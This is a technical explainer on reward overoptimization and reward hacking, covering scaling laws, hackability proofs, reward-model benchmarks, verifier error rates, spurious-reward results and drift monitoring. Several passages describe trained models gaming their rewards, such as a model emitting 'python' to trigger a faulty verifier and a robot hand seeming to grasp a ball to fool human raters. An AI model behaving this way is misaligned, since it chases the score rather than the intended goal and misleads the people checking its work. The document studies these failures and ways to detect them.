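Pan's team wrote their rewards by hand. For reward models learned from preferences, the classic experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the true reward at every stage of training would have needed a vast number of human judgements, so they used a stand-in for the humans:

1. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They call this the "gold" model.
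2. They had a language model write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and recorded which response in each pair the gold model scored higher. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back 10% for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training of the language model: it writes n responses, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score, they found that these curves fit well:

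- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao's team fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

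Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, as the 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to conflict with the traffic result, but two sizes are too few to settle the question.

A KL penalty didn't help in these experiments either. It made training settle earlier, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty, so stopping early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

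The harm a faulty reward does also depends on the optimisation method. In the three-output example, best-of-16 sampling gives a mean true reward of 0.76, far above the peak of 0.548 for training with a KL penalty. Best-of-n depends only on which output scores highest, whereas the exponential tilting produced by KL-penalised training also depends on the size of the difference, and the exploit scores twice as high as a good answer. Best-of-n still fails if n is large enough. At n = 100 it picks an exploit 63% of the time, and the true reward falls to 0.37. Gao's team found the opposite difference between the methods, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak than best-of-n.

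#### Why random error doesn't explain the fall

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gain in true reward is then the gain in proxy reward multiplied by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. With noise of this kind, the proxy reward rises faster than the true reward, but more optimisation never lowers the true reward. The gold score did fall, so the errors must have been of another kind. Gao's team mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

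This design treats the gold model's own faults as correct. It also leaves out the errors people may make by choosing responses that merely look good. The curves describe how a small model fails to copy a larger one, which is only part of the gap between a reward model and what people want.

#### How much does more data help?

Gao's team did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the highest gold score each could reach grew roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

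They also derived a limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. Aouad's team therefore recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Having 500 times as many comparisons would justify about 6 more units of KL divergence.

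The formula fitted well for every size of proxy, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest one. It also held up when the researchers added random error that reversed about a third of the comparisons, mostly between responses with similar scores. The newer work agrees with the older on the rise and fall, and adds that more data postpones the fall only slowly. Both have the same main weakness, because they used another reward model in place of people. The newer work tested best-of-n and exponential tilting on stored responses, but not reinforcement learning.

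### Is any imperfect reward safe to optimise?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues looked for proxies that are safe however training proceeds. They call a proxy "hackable" if one possible model earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either definitely cleans each room or definitely doesn't.

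This second proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first robot earns more proxy reward than the second (0.6 against 0.5) but less true reward (0.6 against 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a model can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible models exactly as the true reward does, or in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is the same for every model. This still holds if we consider only models with nearly the best proxy reward. Language models sample their outputs, so in practice nearly every imperfect reward is hackable.

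The proof covers only environments with a finite number of states and actions. It also doesn't show that training will go wrong, because a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never produce the two models in question. Skalse's team acknowledge that their definition may be too strict.

#### Low average error

A reward that is nearly right on average can still produce a bad model. In the three-output example, the proxy is wrong by 2 on 1% of outputs, so its average error is only 0.02. Training on it with no penalty would end with a model that produces only exploits. The model's true reward would be 0, when it could have been 1. Researchers call this shortfall from the best achievable true reward "regret".

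A low enough average error does guarantee low regret. If the average error is ε and the rarest output has probability q before training, the regret can't exceed ε/q. An error of size s on an output with probability q adds sq to the average, so no error can be larger than ε/q. In the example, the limit is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is too high to be useful. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.001. If the rarest output occurred once in a million, the average error would have to be below one ten-millionth, and language models have outputs far rarer than one in a million.

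#### Limiting the KL divergence

The KL penalty is supposed to make such rare outputs too expensive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

Suppose training raises the probability of a rare kind of output from q to a much larger, but still small, probability a, and otherwise leaves the model's behavior unchanged. The KL divergence from the starting model is then roughly a log(a/q). If proxy rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion of the starting model's outputs, a trained model that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If rewards above a million occur once in a billion billion outputs, a model that produces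 them once in every 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003.

These figures come from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls relatively slowly. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and true quality isn't, a model can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while its true reward barely changes. With a light-tailed distribution, such as the exponential, rewards above 1,000 would be so rare that the same gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10.

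Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models, whose rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs to which one of them gave extreme rewards. A language model that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward.

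That search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. Kwa's team think it fails in practice and suspect that this explains why Gao's gold scores fell. Even if errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the most extreme scores will nearly all belong to mediocre outputs when scores are noisy for those outputs and exact for excellent ones.

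A limited reward range rules out this kind of failure but not overoptimization. In the three-output example no reward exceeds 2.

#### Correlated proxies

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some starting model, which is what developers can reasonably hope for. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a model with less true reward than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse's team, and uses it to prove that its own corrected rewards aren't hackable.

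In the three-output example, the proxy has a correlation of 0.40 with the true reward before training. The model at λ = 0.5 has hacked the proxy, because its true reward has fallen to 0.516 from 0.540 at the start. A model slightly past the peak in true reward has overoptimised the proxy but not yet hacked it in this sense, because its true reward is still above the starting value.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty based on χ² divergence instead of KL divergence can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The χ² divergence is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x) over all outputs x, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when an output that is rare under Q becomes common under P. At λ = 0.25 in the example, the exploits contribute about 3 to the KL divergence and 50 to the χ² divergence.

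For single outputs, a guarantee of this kind follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

true gain / σ<sub>T</sub> ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ<sub>P</sub> − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

where r is the correlation before training, and σ<sub>T</sub> and σ<sub>P</sub> are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards. At λ = 1 it guarantees a true gain of at least 0.006, and the actual gain is 0.007. At λ = 0.5 it allows a loss of up to 0.027, and the actual loss is 0.024.

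In tasks with many steps, the usual penalty can miss important differences between models because it compares only the actions they choose. For example, a tiny change in steering, repeated every second, can put a car in a ditch. Laidlaw's team instead compare how often each model reaches each situation and takes each action there. In tests on traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and RLHF, this led to higher true reward than the usual penalty.

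The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of r, which requires true rewards for a sample of the starting model's outputs. An audit of 200 random outputs has a 13% chance of including no exploits. The auditor would then calculate r = 1 and wrongly conclude from the formula that every gain in proxy reward was matched by a gain in true reward. The correlation also depends on whose behaviour is sampled. Laidlaw's team found that higher average speed went with shorter commutes under typical human driving, whereas Pan's team found a negative correlation in the merging task with the models they trained.

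### Testing the reward where training will take the model

The proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has peaked, so it can't show when to stop training. Developers need people, or some other more reliable method, to score a random sample of outputs at several checkpoints, and then need to keep the checkpoint with the highest true reward. In the example, a few dozen outputs would be enough to reveal the collapse at λ = 0.25, but detecting the smaller decline between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5 would take about 500 outputs from each checkpoint. The same samples also show whether the proxy and true rewards still have a positive covariance, and so whether further training is likely to help.

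Developers can look for exploits before the main training run by testing the reward on outputs optimised to score highly on it. Best-of-n sampling is a way to do this that takes little compute. Suppose the model writes 100 answers to each of 50 questions, and an expert reads only the highest-scoring answer to each. In the example, about 32 of those 50 answers would be exploits. An expert who read 50 random answers would probably find one or none.

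If only one output in 10,000 is an exploit, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will be an exploit about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 63% of the time. The larger search takes more computing time but no more of the expert's time. Even so, it may not move as far from the starting model as reinforcement learning, which went much further in Gao's experiments. A more demanding test is to train a trial model well past the expected stopping point, with a weak penalty, and have experts read its outputs. Pan's results are a reason to repeat this test with the largest model and longest training run the developer plans to use, because a smaller model may not find the exploit.

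Comparing a new model's actions with those of a trusted one is less dependable. Pan's team tested several such detectors on five tasks, and each had an AUC below 60% (chance is 50%) on at least one task.

When a test uncovers exploits, developers can add them to the comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao's team calculated that dividing a reinforcement learning run into k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the distances from each stage add up. The team didn't test this prediction.

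All of these checks rely on people being able to recognise an exploit. In an earlier experiment that Gao's team mention, a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The people giving the feedback had rewarded this, so asking them to score a sample of its attempts would not have revealed the problem.

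## Do tests of reward models and automatic graders predict how the trained model will behave?

Training a language model against every candidate reward would take too much compute, so developers usually compare the candidates on a fixed set of outputs first. They test reward models on pairs of outputs that people have ranked, and verifiers on answers already marked right or wrong.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

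Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to train a reward model, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

P = exp(r<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(r<sub>1</sub>) + exp(r<sub>2</sub>)),

where r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the two rewards. Only the difference between them matters. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For each pair in the data, the training program adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

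log(1 + exp(r<sub>rejected</sub> − r<sub>chosen</sub>)),

which is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher and large when the rejected one does.

Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model orders correctly. It does not measure the reward margin, which is how much higher the chosen answer scores than the rejected one.

### Swapped preference labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how much label error a reward model's ranking accuracy can hide. The experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose between two replies from an AI assistant. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs and left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data, some starting from DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and others from Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

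Ranking accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped. The average margin shrank much faster. On a curve that Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved with 16.3% of the labels swapped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

A smaller difference in reward between two answers is not a fault in itself. If 90% of people prefer answer 1, swapping 20% of the labels at random lowers the share of labels favoring answer 1 to 74%. The best-fitting difference in reward falls from 2.2 to about 1.05, but answer 1 still scores higher.

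Wu's reward models also changed their rankings, however. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. For accuracy to fall by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. (Two models trained on the original labels would probably disagree on some pairs too, so the swaps may not explain all of these changes.)

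The rewards also came to depend more on answer length, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information about what people prefer, and the correlation fell to 0.15 as the scores bunched together. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.39, so longer answers still tended to rank higher.

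Real labelling errors may do more damage than random swaps, because people probably make most of their mistakes on pairs with small margins. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins changed the ranking of only 23%.

Another of Wu's experiments suggests that many preferences are weak. Fifty online workers chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice. In 200 trials, the page showed them the reply they had rejected as if they had selected it, and 91% of the time they didn't object. The workers had already chosen before the swap, so this doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. But they agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

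Wu finally used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. For every reward model, even the one trained with 50% of labels swapped, the chosen answers' scores rose as the number of answers grew. This is not evidence of quality, since the highest of 64 random numbers also tends to be higher than the highest of four. Wu also scored the chosen answers with the reward model trained on the original labels. By that measure, the improvement over random choice was 0.335 with no swaps and about zero with 50% swapped. The 0.335 overstates the improvement because the answers were chosen and judged using training on the same labels.

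### Benchmark scores and training results

The RewardBench 2 benchmark has 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, then used each of 113 reward models to choose among the answers. The correlation between the RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

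The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. It could help a developer reject a poor reward model but not choose among decent ones. Malik and colleagues used 17 different reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, raising the average to around 60.

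Some reward models with top benchmark scores produced much worse results than this. They had been built from a different model than the one being trained. Even a reward model built from Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training the Tulu model, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on a different collection of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of using the finished reward model.

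Best-of-16 sampling is an easier case because the reward model only has to rank answers that the starting model already writes. The KL divergence from the starting model is at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, while reinforcement learning can move the model much further. The training results may also look too good because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. A reward model that first improved the language model and later made it worse could still appear successful.

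### Why some wrong rankings are harmless

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a language model slowly. Razin and colleagues showed in 2025 that this happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the language model writes. If good answers score 0.51 and bad ones 0.50, the push towards good answers is a hundredth as strong as with scores of 1 and 0. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, as is usual when training with a verifier, removes this difference in scale.

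Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that some reward errors can even speed up training. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% and a bad one 79%, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

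The average reward is −0.62, so the push is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent answer and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The model first learns to give the mediocre answer nearly every time. It then improves very slowly, because the excellent answer is rare and only slightly better than the new average.

If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward is −0.98 and training makes only the excellent answer more likely, so the model learns it sooner. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start of training.

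Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the current average generally becomes less common, whether its reward is slightly too low or far too low. Shang and colleagues also prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs are harmless for a limited amount of training. How improbable the outputs must be depends on the length of training. The required probability falls exponentially with training time, so rare exploits can still be dangerous.

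They used these results to design "harm-aware" accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer in the example scores below the average reward of the language model's own answers to that prompt. The same reward model can therefore get different scores with different language models. However, a reward model that scored every test answer below that average would get 100% without ranking anything correctly.

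Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.3, so the experiment can't reliably show how much better harm-aware accuracy is for any one language model.

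### A high average can hide the failure that training amplifies

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied rewards that come from a model watching a robot through a camera. In one simulated task, they trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from an existing reward model called Robometer. They used the simulator to record which drawer the robot actually opened.

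Before training, Robometer looked accurate. Its AUC for telling successes from failures was 0.850. When the failure consisted of opening the wrong drawer, however, the AUC was only 0.539, close to chance. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of all failures. In most of the others the robot achieved very little, and Robometer could easily tell those from successes. The overall figure is a weighted average:

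0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training with the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. Robometer's AUC and the robot's success rate both looked good, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

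The exponential tilting formula explains why both outcomes became more common. With a strong KL penalty, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the robot's overall average. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall. In the earlier example with three kinds of output, good outputs and exploits also both score above the average.

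Luo and colleagues turned this into a test that developers can run before training:

1. Run the untrained robot a few hundred times.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if their average reward is higher than that of the runs they could replace.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run, so the test compared those failures with the overall average. On a second task, stacking a red cube, the robot mostly stacked the wrong cube in place of the right one, so the test compared wrong-cube stacks with successes. The test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. It flagged one stacking arrangement, where wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%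 of runs. In two other arrangements with the same reward model, they fell to zero.

The test took at most 512 robot runs, while training the robot once took 5,040. The test also led to a repair. After each run, the simulator put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, redrew the images and sent them to Robometer, so a robot that had opened the wrong drawer received little reward. Training with these images raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

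The effect also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after simulated training with Robometer. But all nine studies involved just two tasks, and the evaluators already knew which failure to look for. To use the test, someone must define the failure category, and the untrained robot's runs must include some examples of it, so the test would miss an exploit that first appears during training.

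### Error rates of verifiers

Gupta and Joshi combine a verifier's false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and its false negative rate (the share of correct answers it rejects) into a single number,

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

When a verifier's error rate depends only on whether an answer is correct, J is the average reward for correct answers minus the average reward for wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones, the averages are 0.1 and 0.7, so J is 0.6. A theoretical analysis predicts that verifier errors slow learning when J is positive, stop it when J is zero, and make the model worse when J is negative. Experiments on code generation were consistent with this, although accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J. With J at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most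 errors were accepted wrong answers and 16.0 when most were rejected correct ones, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier.

The two rates are a poor guide to the trained model's behaviour if the model can learn to trigger false positives. In experiments by Egashira's team, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, training with a verifier that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced a model's arithmetic accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The model didn't learn to exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time. An audit of outputs from before training could find a similarly low false positive rate in both cases, because few of those outputs would contain the word.

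A grader's error rates can also change as the model it grades improves. In one experiment outside reinforcement learning, a verifier without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

Accuracy on a fixed test predicts training results only roughly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were 81% accurate or less made a model worse, while those that were 92% accurate or more improved it. But a verifier that was far more accurate than a popular rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A reward model for individual reasoning steps withstood deliberate attacks before training, but a model in training still exploited it.

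#### Correcting for the error rates

Cai and colleagues propose a "backward" correction, which uses both error rates, and a "forward" correction, which needs only the false negative rate. The backward correction divides by J, so its results become very noisy when J is small.

A developer can easily make the mistake of applying the backward correction before the rewards are normalized, where it has no effect. Normalization subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes any shift or change of scale. If the verifier accepts one answer in four, for example, the accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others −0.6, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or the corrected values 1.5 and −0.17. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization.

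One method estimates a rule-based checker's false negative rate by having a small language model recheck some of the answers the checker rejected. These rechecks are called "appeals". Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the small model rechecks 40 of the rejected answers and accepts 6. That suggests about 60 of the 400 rejections were wrong, which gives a false negative rate of 60 / (600 + 60), or about 9%. The calculation assumes that all 600 accepted answers are correct and that the small model makes no mistakes. The method averages the estimate over recent training steps, so it can follow gradual changes.

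These are the average accuracies on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
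| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction improved on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rewarding answers that the plain checker rejected but the small model accepted was worse than using the plain checker alone for three of the four models, possibly because the small model also accepted some wrong answers. Using the small model to judge every answer was even worse, and it left Llama less accurate than before training.

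Cai and colleagues also tested errors that their theory doesn't cover. They had the verifier reject 45% of correct answers in some formats and 5% in others, and accept 20% of wrong answers. Uncorrected training reduced the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the corrections raised it to more than 31%. But the false positives were equally likely in every format, so the model couldn't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has tested either correction against exploitable false positives. They also cite an experiment with wrong answer keys made from a model's own mistakes, in which the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

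### Gains from random rewards

Developers often take a higher benchmark score after training as evidence that the reward was good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on this by training models with rewards that contained no useful information about which answers were right. One reward was assigned at random, one favoured answers in a particular format, and one favoured wrong answers.

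Shao and colleagues reported these gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of 500 problems called MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Required format | 13.8 points |

The results depended heavily on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from such rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

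One explanation is clipping, a rule that limits how much each training update can change the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 90% can fall to its lower limit of 72% but can't rise to its upper limit of 108%. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping restricts only the downward changes, so likely tokens tend to become even more likely. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code, which correlates with correct answers.

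Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems before. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On problems the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling, which would explain why a model that had memorised the answers didn't give them before training.

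Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and concluded that the effect of clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes entropy (how varied the model's outputs are). *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a way to find out what a model can already do. In its experiments on OLMo-2, two starting models changed by different amounts after training on identical outputs and random rewards. Training on strings of random tokens also had a very different effect when a mathematics instruction was included, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models.

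Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the size of the reported gains. They compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao's team, with the scores from official releases or standardised tests. An unsuitable prompt makes the starting model's score too low, so training can appear to improve the model's reasoning when it has only taught the model how to present an answer.

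These disputes affect much of the evidence about verifiers. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. In the experiments by Cai's team, training with the rule-based checker raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 26.9 points, only 5.5 points more than Shao's team achieved with random rewards. The two teams used different settings, so the difference does not precisely measure the checker's contribution. The comparison between corrected and uncorrected training is more convincing because both versions started from the same model, and the correction also helped Llama.

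### The random-reward control run

Developers can test whether a reward was informative by repeating the training with a random reward while keeping everything else the same, including the starting model, the prompts, the number of steps and the final test. A convenient way to randomize the reward is to shuffle the verifier's rewards among the answers to each question. Each question then keeps the same number of accepted answers, but acceptance no longer depends on an answer's content.

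In the experiment by Shao's team, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, and only that difference is evidence that the information in the reward helped. With 500 problems and accuracies near 75%, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 7.7-point difference is probably not due to chance. The random-reward control should still include several runs, because training with the same settings can produce noticeably different models.

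Gupta and Joshi recommend another control that rewards only the required format. If it improves the model as much as the real verifier does, the model may have learned only how to present its answers. They also recommend using more than one model family, and using test problems published after the models' training data was collected.

A reward that beats both controls is informative but may still be wrong. Robometer raised the success rate on the drawer task, so it would probably have beaten a random reward, but it also led the robot to open the wrong drawer.

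## What can monitoring detect when the signal it relies on is wrong?

Monitoring continues after validation for as long as a model is in use or in training. Most monitors compare the present with an earlier period, so they can miss an error that was there from the start.

### Drift monitors

An input-drift monitor compares the cases a model receives now with those from a reference period, often the one that supplied the training data. A common measure is the population stability index,

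PSI = Σ (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) ln(a<sub>i</sub>/b<sub>i</sub>),

where b<sub>i</sub> is the share of cases in category i during the reference period and a<sub>i</sub> is the share now. The index is zero if no share has changed, and a common rule of thumb ignores values below 0.1. An output-drift monitor makes the same comparison for the model's predictions. A performance monitor waits for the labels to arrive and counts how often the predictions match them.

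In the earlier hospital example, a tenth of the scans come from a mobile unit that records every diagnosis wrongly, and model B has learned to copy those errors. As long as the unit keeps sending a tenth of the scans, the inputs and outputs look the same every month. Measured accuracy stays at 95% and true accuracy at 85%, so none of the three monitors raises an alarm.

If someone repairs the unit's software, Model B's measured accuracy drops from 95% to 85% and the performance monitor raises an alarm. The accuracy drops because the labels are now correct and the model is still wrong on every scan from the unit. An engineer who trusts the old labels might conclude that the repair broke something.

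If the unit instead starts sending a fifth of the scans, model B's true accuracy falls to about 76%, but its measured accuracy rises slightly, to 96%. An input monitor that tracks where scans come from would give a PSI of only 0.08, although the unit's share has doubled.

Reporting accuracy separately for each source can reveal wrong labels, but only with some models. Model A, which ignores the unit's stamp, would match none of the labels on the unit's scans, and that would surely prompt an investigation. Model B would match all of them, so its accuracy would give no reason to investigate.

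A small random audit each month can reveal the stable error. With 50 scans a month, the estimate of model B's true accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points, so one month's audit could easily miss the ten-point gap. Pooling four months of audits reduces the standard error to 2.5 points, which is enough to detect the gap.

### When decisions create the next labels

Labelling errors can also grow over time if the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that decides where to send police on the basis of past recorded crime. They used a simple model with one officer and two districts:

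1. An urn contains a red ball for each past incident in district A and a black ball for each one in district B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district it stands for.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, a ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so two districts with the same crime rate should each get half. The urn instead settles at a random share, with probabilities that depend on the balls it started with. If it started with one of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

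Ensign and colleagues prove that when patrols are assigned based on the crimes earlier patrols found, the share going to the district with more crime tends to 100%. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, B should get about 52% of patrols, in proportion to its crime rate. But each crime found in B leads to more visits there, and officers then find more crimes in B because they visit it more often.

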